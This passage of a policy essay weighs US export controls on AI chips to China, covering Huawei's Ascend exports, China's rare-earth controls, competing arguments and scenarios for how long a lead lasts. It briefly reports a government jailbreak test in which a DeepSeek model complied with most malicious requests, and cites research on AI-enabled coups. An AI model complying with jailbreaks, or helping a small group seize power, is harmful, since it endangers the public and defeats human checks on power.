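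Denying China technology may have removed a restraint on its exports, since Moscow might have had some say over them if China had still needed Soviet specialists and parts. But China's rivalry with India gave it a reason to arm Pakistan that didn't depend on the denial, and suppliers that nobody had cut off, such as France and the Soviet Union, spread weapons technology too.

A country doesn't have to be rich or technologically advanced to supply missiles. In June 1999 Indian customs officers searched a North Korean ship and found 148 crates of supposed water purification machinery. The crates held machine tools, missile parts and blueprints for Scud missiles, probably bound for Pakistan. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, uses the case to argue that traditional controls largely fail to stop such "secondary" suppliers, though they can slow a buyer's program or make it more expensive.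 North Korea could sell a missile based on old Soviet designs because its customers had few other sellers. A rival maker of AI chips has a harder time finding customers, since most of them can buy from Nvidia.

### Huawei's chips abroad

Huawei is trying to become a supplier of AI accelerators, but its exports still seem very small. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that there were no noteworthy clusters of Ascend chips outside China. Since then, Huawei has announced or discussed many foreign projects.

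| Market | Position in 2026 | Known number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Government considering the 910C for a $494 million project (September) | None given |
| South Korea | Huawei reportedly planning a launch in the fourth quarter (July) | None given |
| Latin America | Huawei considering it (June) | None given |
| Egypt | Huawei exploring the market (September) | None given |
| Overseas cloud customers | Ascend 950 computing for rent since 30 November | None given |

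The Malaysian project is the most advanced of the possible sales, but Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reports that Malaysia had not announced a supplier. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* is therefore premature in describing the project as the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones. Washington had warned other countries against using the same Huawei chips, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan for 3,000 Ascend units and then withdrew the remarks.

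The other plans are vaguer. Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, describes the Korean launch as Huawei's first there. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reports only that the company was considering deploying the chips in Latin America. The Straits Times mentions Egypt as a market Huawei was exploring. According to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), the rental service is the only offer definitely open to foreign customers.

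There seems to be no public total for Ascend exports. But even if Huawei received the whole Malaysian budget, that would be only about 4 percent of its expected AI chip revenue for 2026. The 910C also has many foreign parts, which would make it an odd symbol of Chinese independence. Huawei can't yet fill its orders at home, so for now each chip it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers.

American policy may help Huawei find buyers. The November 2026 rule required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, which gives Malaysian officials another reason to want a second supplier. China is already much more successful at exporting AI models than chips. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, says that in the year after DeepSeek released its R1 model, downloads of new Chinese models exceeded downloads of new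 models from any other country.

### Lost leverage

A state can win concessions by offering technology that the other side still wants. In October 1997 China promised the United States in writing that it would make no new nuclear deals with Iran, and President Clinton responded by announcing that he would approve exports of advanced American nuclear technology. According to the Wisconsin Project, American officials said the following year that a Chinese sale of uranium-processing material to Iran had fallen through after they protested. China had been a nuclear power for more than thirty years by then, but it still wanted better reactors, so the United States still had leverage over its nuclear trade.

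With AI chips, too, there are some things China can do without and others it still wants. After Washington agreed to license Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The United States is unlikely to win much from China by offering to sell it chips that Beijing is keeping out.

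Chinese companies reacted very differently when they faced losing rented computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data center plans. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Lau thought the rule would probably affect Tencent's training schedule. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia that would have served ByteDance.

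An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centers provide roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. One million H100s is slightly more than all the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. Washington therefore still has considerable leverage over Chinese AI companies, but using that leverage reduces it. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) describes investors buying shares in Huawei's suppliers within two weeks of the new rule because they expected AI developers to switch to domestic chips.

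### China's own export controls

China began to restrict rare earths on a large scale in April 2025, when it required export licenses for seven of them. It was responding to American tariffs rather than to chip controls. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* estimates that Chinese officials had approved only a quarter of applications by June. Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car.

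On 28 May President Trump told American suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China. Two weeks later in London, China agreed to resume supplies of rare earths and magnets, and the United States agreed to let Chinese students into its universities. China's withholding of those materials helped to end the software ban, which Washington lifted in early July after about five weeks.

The Chinese rules of October 2025 went much further. Notice 61 covered goods made outside China, notably parts for chips and AI, if they contained certain Chinese rare earths (*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, CSET translation, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives the threshold as 0.1 percent of the product's value.

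Many of China's rare-earth export controls closely followed American practice. Freshfields' *China intensifies export controls over rare earths and related technologies* points out that China extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed companies ten days after the United States adopted the same rule. China also singled out logic chips of 14 nm and below for case-by-case review, a threshold that almost matches the American definition of an advanced chip.

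Trump and President Xi agreed to a truce soon afterwards. China paused the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with its ownership rule. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the Chinese pause now runs until 10 January 2027. A separate suspension covers gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

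China already dominated rare earths by 2010, so American chip controls did not give it this power. They did provide a model for its rules, and probably a grievance. China has since extended its controls beyond minerals, announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would restrict exports of legged robots and related items from 29 December. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) lists the official reasons, including possible military uses and China's duty to prevent proliferation. Western governments have long given the same reasons for restricting exports to China.

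The American response to the rare earth controls also tests the acceleration argument, with the United States as the excluded state. The Defense Department had invested more than $439 million in domestic supply since 2020. Yet CSIS expected MP Materials, the main American producer, to be making magnets at a rate of only 1,000 tons a year by the end of 2025, compared with 138,000 tons in China in 2018. The United States is rich and had known of the danger for 15 years, but it was still far from replacing its supplier. This could change, since the full restrictions are recent.

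### The arguments of 2025 and 2026

Amodei's case for controls depends on timing. In January 2025 he expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would require millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China did not have them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. They could use it to build still better AI, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one. If China did get the chips, Amodei feared it could take a commanding lead by putting more talent and money into military uses and drawing on its larger industrial base.

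In *2028* (2026), Anthropic says that stricter controls, and measures to stop Chinese firms from using American models' answers to copy them, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expects the benefits to build up, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to save computing power. Like Gregory Allen of CSIS, it argues that China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it loses no chip revenue when China can't buy chips because it doesn't sell them.

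Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had gone from 95 percent of the Chinese market to zero, and that he could not imagine a policymaker thinking that was a good idea (Brussels Report). He was describing Nvidia's share at that moment; for the year as a whole, Hutong's analyst gives Nvidia 55 percent of China's AI chip market. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, but people with less at stake make the same argument. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that no company can build a billion-dollar business on chips that the next change of rules may take away, so Chinese firms choose suppliers they can count on, and their orders pay for Huawei's research. Developers who learn Huawei's software also stop improving Nvidia's. Castro accepts that the controls have delayed projects, but thinks they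 will eventually leave the United States with a stronger competitor. ITIF's supporters include corporations, which may have an interest in open trade.

Castro convincingly explains why Chinese firms changed suppliers, but it is less clear that selling them chips would bring them back. He acknowledges that Chinese agencies often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington eases its rules. If so, much of the loss critics describe has already happened, and ending the controls would give Chinese companies more computing power without making them dependent again. Castro also says much of China's computing power goes unused. That may be true of badly planned data centers, but Kok and colleagues report that DeepSeek and other buyers are waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

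A third position puts less weight on who is ahead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, neither of whom sells chips or models, argue that AI will transform the economy over decades because organizations take a long time to change how they work. They distrust policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, because they think such policies are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning defenses such as better computer security that limit harm no matter who has the technology. On this view, being a year ahead in models is worth little if the rest of the economy needs ten years to use them.

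Some supporters of controls agree with critics that China will eventually rely less on Western technology. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that it was unrealistic to expect China to depend on that technology forever. He thought controls gained time, and said "the question is what we do with that time". James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security also expected China to develop its own AI chip industry eventually.

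### Research spending at American and allied firms

If controls weakened the companies that lost Chinese customers, that harm could cancel the value of any delay. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked for signs of harm in 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. It used managers' statements to investors to identify which companies the controls had affected, and compared research spending at each of the 30 companies in the two years before and after the controls.

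After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. After the 2022 controls, it rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at unaffected companies. The study found no manager who told investors that the controls had reduced innovation.

This is good evidence that the controls did not cause an early collapse in research, but it doesn't show that they helped. The 2022 rules affected the makers of advanced AI chips, which also gained the most from the AI boom. Their spending might have risen even more with Chinese revenue. CSIS itself suggests the boom as an explanation, along with government subsidies, close ties to advanced customers elsewhere, and large profits. It also cites New York Fed research on American export controls in all industries since 1997, which found lower profits and employment at affected companies.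 Two years is too short to show what happens if Huawei starts to take customers in other countries.

### Length, use, speed and what was coming anyway

The value of delay depends mainly on how long it lasts, what the leading side does with it, how quickly AI advances, and how self-sufficient China would have become without it.

The length can be estimated roughly from the gap in computing power. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much as China's AI sector. A country with less can still reach a given level of AI later, once better methods have reduced the computing power needed. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that this requirement falls about fourfold a year. If both countries' computing power also doubles each year and both can use the same methods, then

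lag = ln(11) / ln(4 × 2) ≈ 1.2 years

or about 14 months. If computing power did not grow, the lag would be about 21 months. Both results fall within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. The same formula implies that the recent average lag of seven months would need a gap of only about three to one. Rented chips, and training on the answers of American models, probably explain much of the difference. If so, closing off those routes could lengthen the lag noticeably. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, suggests that the American lead is already stretching from three to six months to nine.

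A company that uses part of its lead for caution gives up that part of the lead. If it is 12 months ahead and spends nine months testing a model before release, it has a three-month lead left. If it uses none of the lead for testing, the lead adds nothing to safety. People who defend controls because they allow more careful development therefore also need a reason to expect companies to slow down.

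A year's lead matters more when AI progress is fast, because more changes in a year. But fast progress could also shorten the delay, since AI may help Chinese engineers design chipmaking tools.

The hardest of the four to know is how far a state would have moved toward self-sufficiency anyway, as the disagreement at CSIS over Chinese chipmaking equipment shows. Denial probably speeds up production, but the gain could be anything from a few months to many years.

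### A fast case and a slow case

Suppose that controls add 12 months to the American lead, and that China becomes self-sufficient in advanced AI chips in 2037 with the controls but would have taken until 2042 without them. The 2037 date is the start of one range of forecasts for commercial production with Chinese EUV machines. Consider two cases that share these assumptions but differ in how quickly progress in AI turns into useful work, and therefore into economic and military power.

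| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work from AI doubles every | 4 months | 24 months |
| Advantage from a 12-month lead | 2^(12/4) = 8-fold | 2^(12/24) ≈ 1.4-fold |
| Years in which AI most changes the balance of power | 2027 to 2030 | 2027 to 2047 |
| Years of earlier Chinese self-sufficiency in that period | 0 | 5 |

In the fast case, the United States has an eightfold advantage in the years that matter most, and China's earlier independence comes too late to affect them. Controls then look worthwhile even if they greatly strengthen Huawei in the 2030s. In the slow case, Castro's objection is strong, because the advantage is modest and for five important years the United States faces an independent rival that would otherwise still have needed foreign chips.

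Changing the other assumptions can reverse either result. If controls add only three months, the advantage in the fast case falls to about 1.7-fold. The same happens if American companies spend nine of their 12 months on testing, though their models would then be safer. In the slow case, if China would have been self-sufficient by 2038 anyway, controls bring its independence forward by just one year. A 1.4-fold advantage that lasts for much of two decades might well outweigh that. If AI helps China build its own chip industry by 2030, early independence becomes a drawback of controls in the fast case too.

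AI adoption may also be faster in some uses than in others. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. Software security is therefore already close to the fast case. Factories, hospitals and armies are likely to be slower because they have to buy equipment and retrain people. A short lead is probably worth most in hacking and defense against it, where a state can use a new model almost at once. This narrower benefit is more plausible than lasting superiority in everything.

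### One center of AI power or two

The discussion so far has treated a stronger Chinese AI industry as bad for the United States. Whether it would be bad for everyone else is a separate dispute.

The main fear is a race. Anthropic argues that if Chinese and American companies were equally advanced, both would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common method for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese safeguards, but they don't show that a race caused the weakness. American companies would also still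 race one another without China. Amodei told ChinaTalk, an interview series, that three to five of them could make models at or near the frontier.

A second chip industry would make joint control of very large training runs harder. A government that wanted to limit them now could work through a few companies, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. If China could make all its own chips, any such limit would need Chinese consent and probably inspections. Rasser supports controls, but he conceded to The Cipher Brief that a self-sufficient China would pose a greater risk of strategic surprise.

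Anthropic thinks that China is most likely to cooperate on safety if the United States has a large lead. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt this. In 1992 China refused to join the other four declared nuclear powers in a pause on testing, and it continued testing until 1996. It had done far fewer tests than the United States or Russia, so a pause would have preserved their advantage. Chinese leaders could see a limit on AI the same way if they were a year or two behind. A large lead might persuade them that they can't catch up, but it could also make them refuse any limit until they've caught up.

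The argument for a second center starts from Amodei's own premise that a temporary lead could become durable. If it did, nobody outside the leading country could restrain whoever controlled the best AI. Anthropic warns that AI could remove a limit on authoritarian governments, which have always needed people to carry out repression. A democratic government could lose this limit too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might seize power even in a democracy by using AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal would normally stop it. A rival with comparable AI might deter such a government from coercing other countries, and smaller states could bargain with both suppliers, as Malaysia may be doing now.

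A foreign rival would do much less for people living under either government. American AI has not stopped surveillance in Xinjiang, and Americans facing a coup would not be protected by China's AI. Competition may even help leaders on both sides justify secrecy and emergency powers. Courts, elections and several independent companies are more direct domestic checks on a government or a company, and they don't require a second state to reach the frontier of AI. But they offer little protection to other countries, which have no say in Washington or Beijing and may reasonably prefer that neither has a monopoly.
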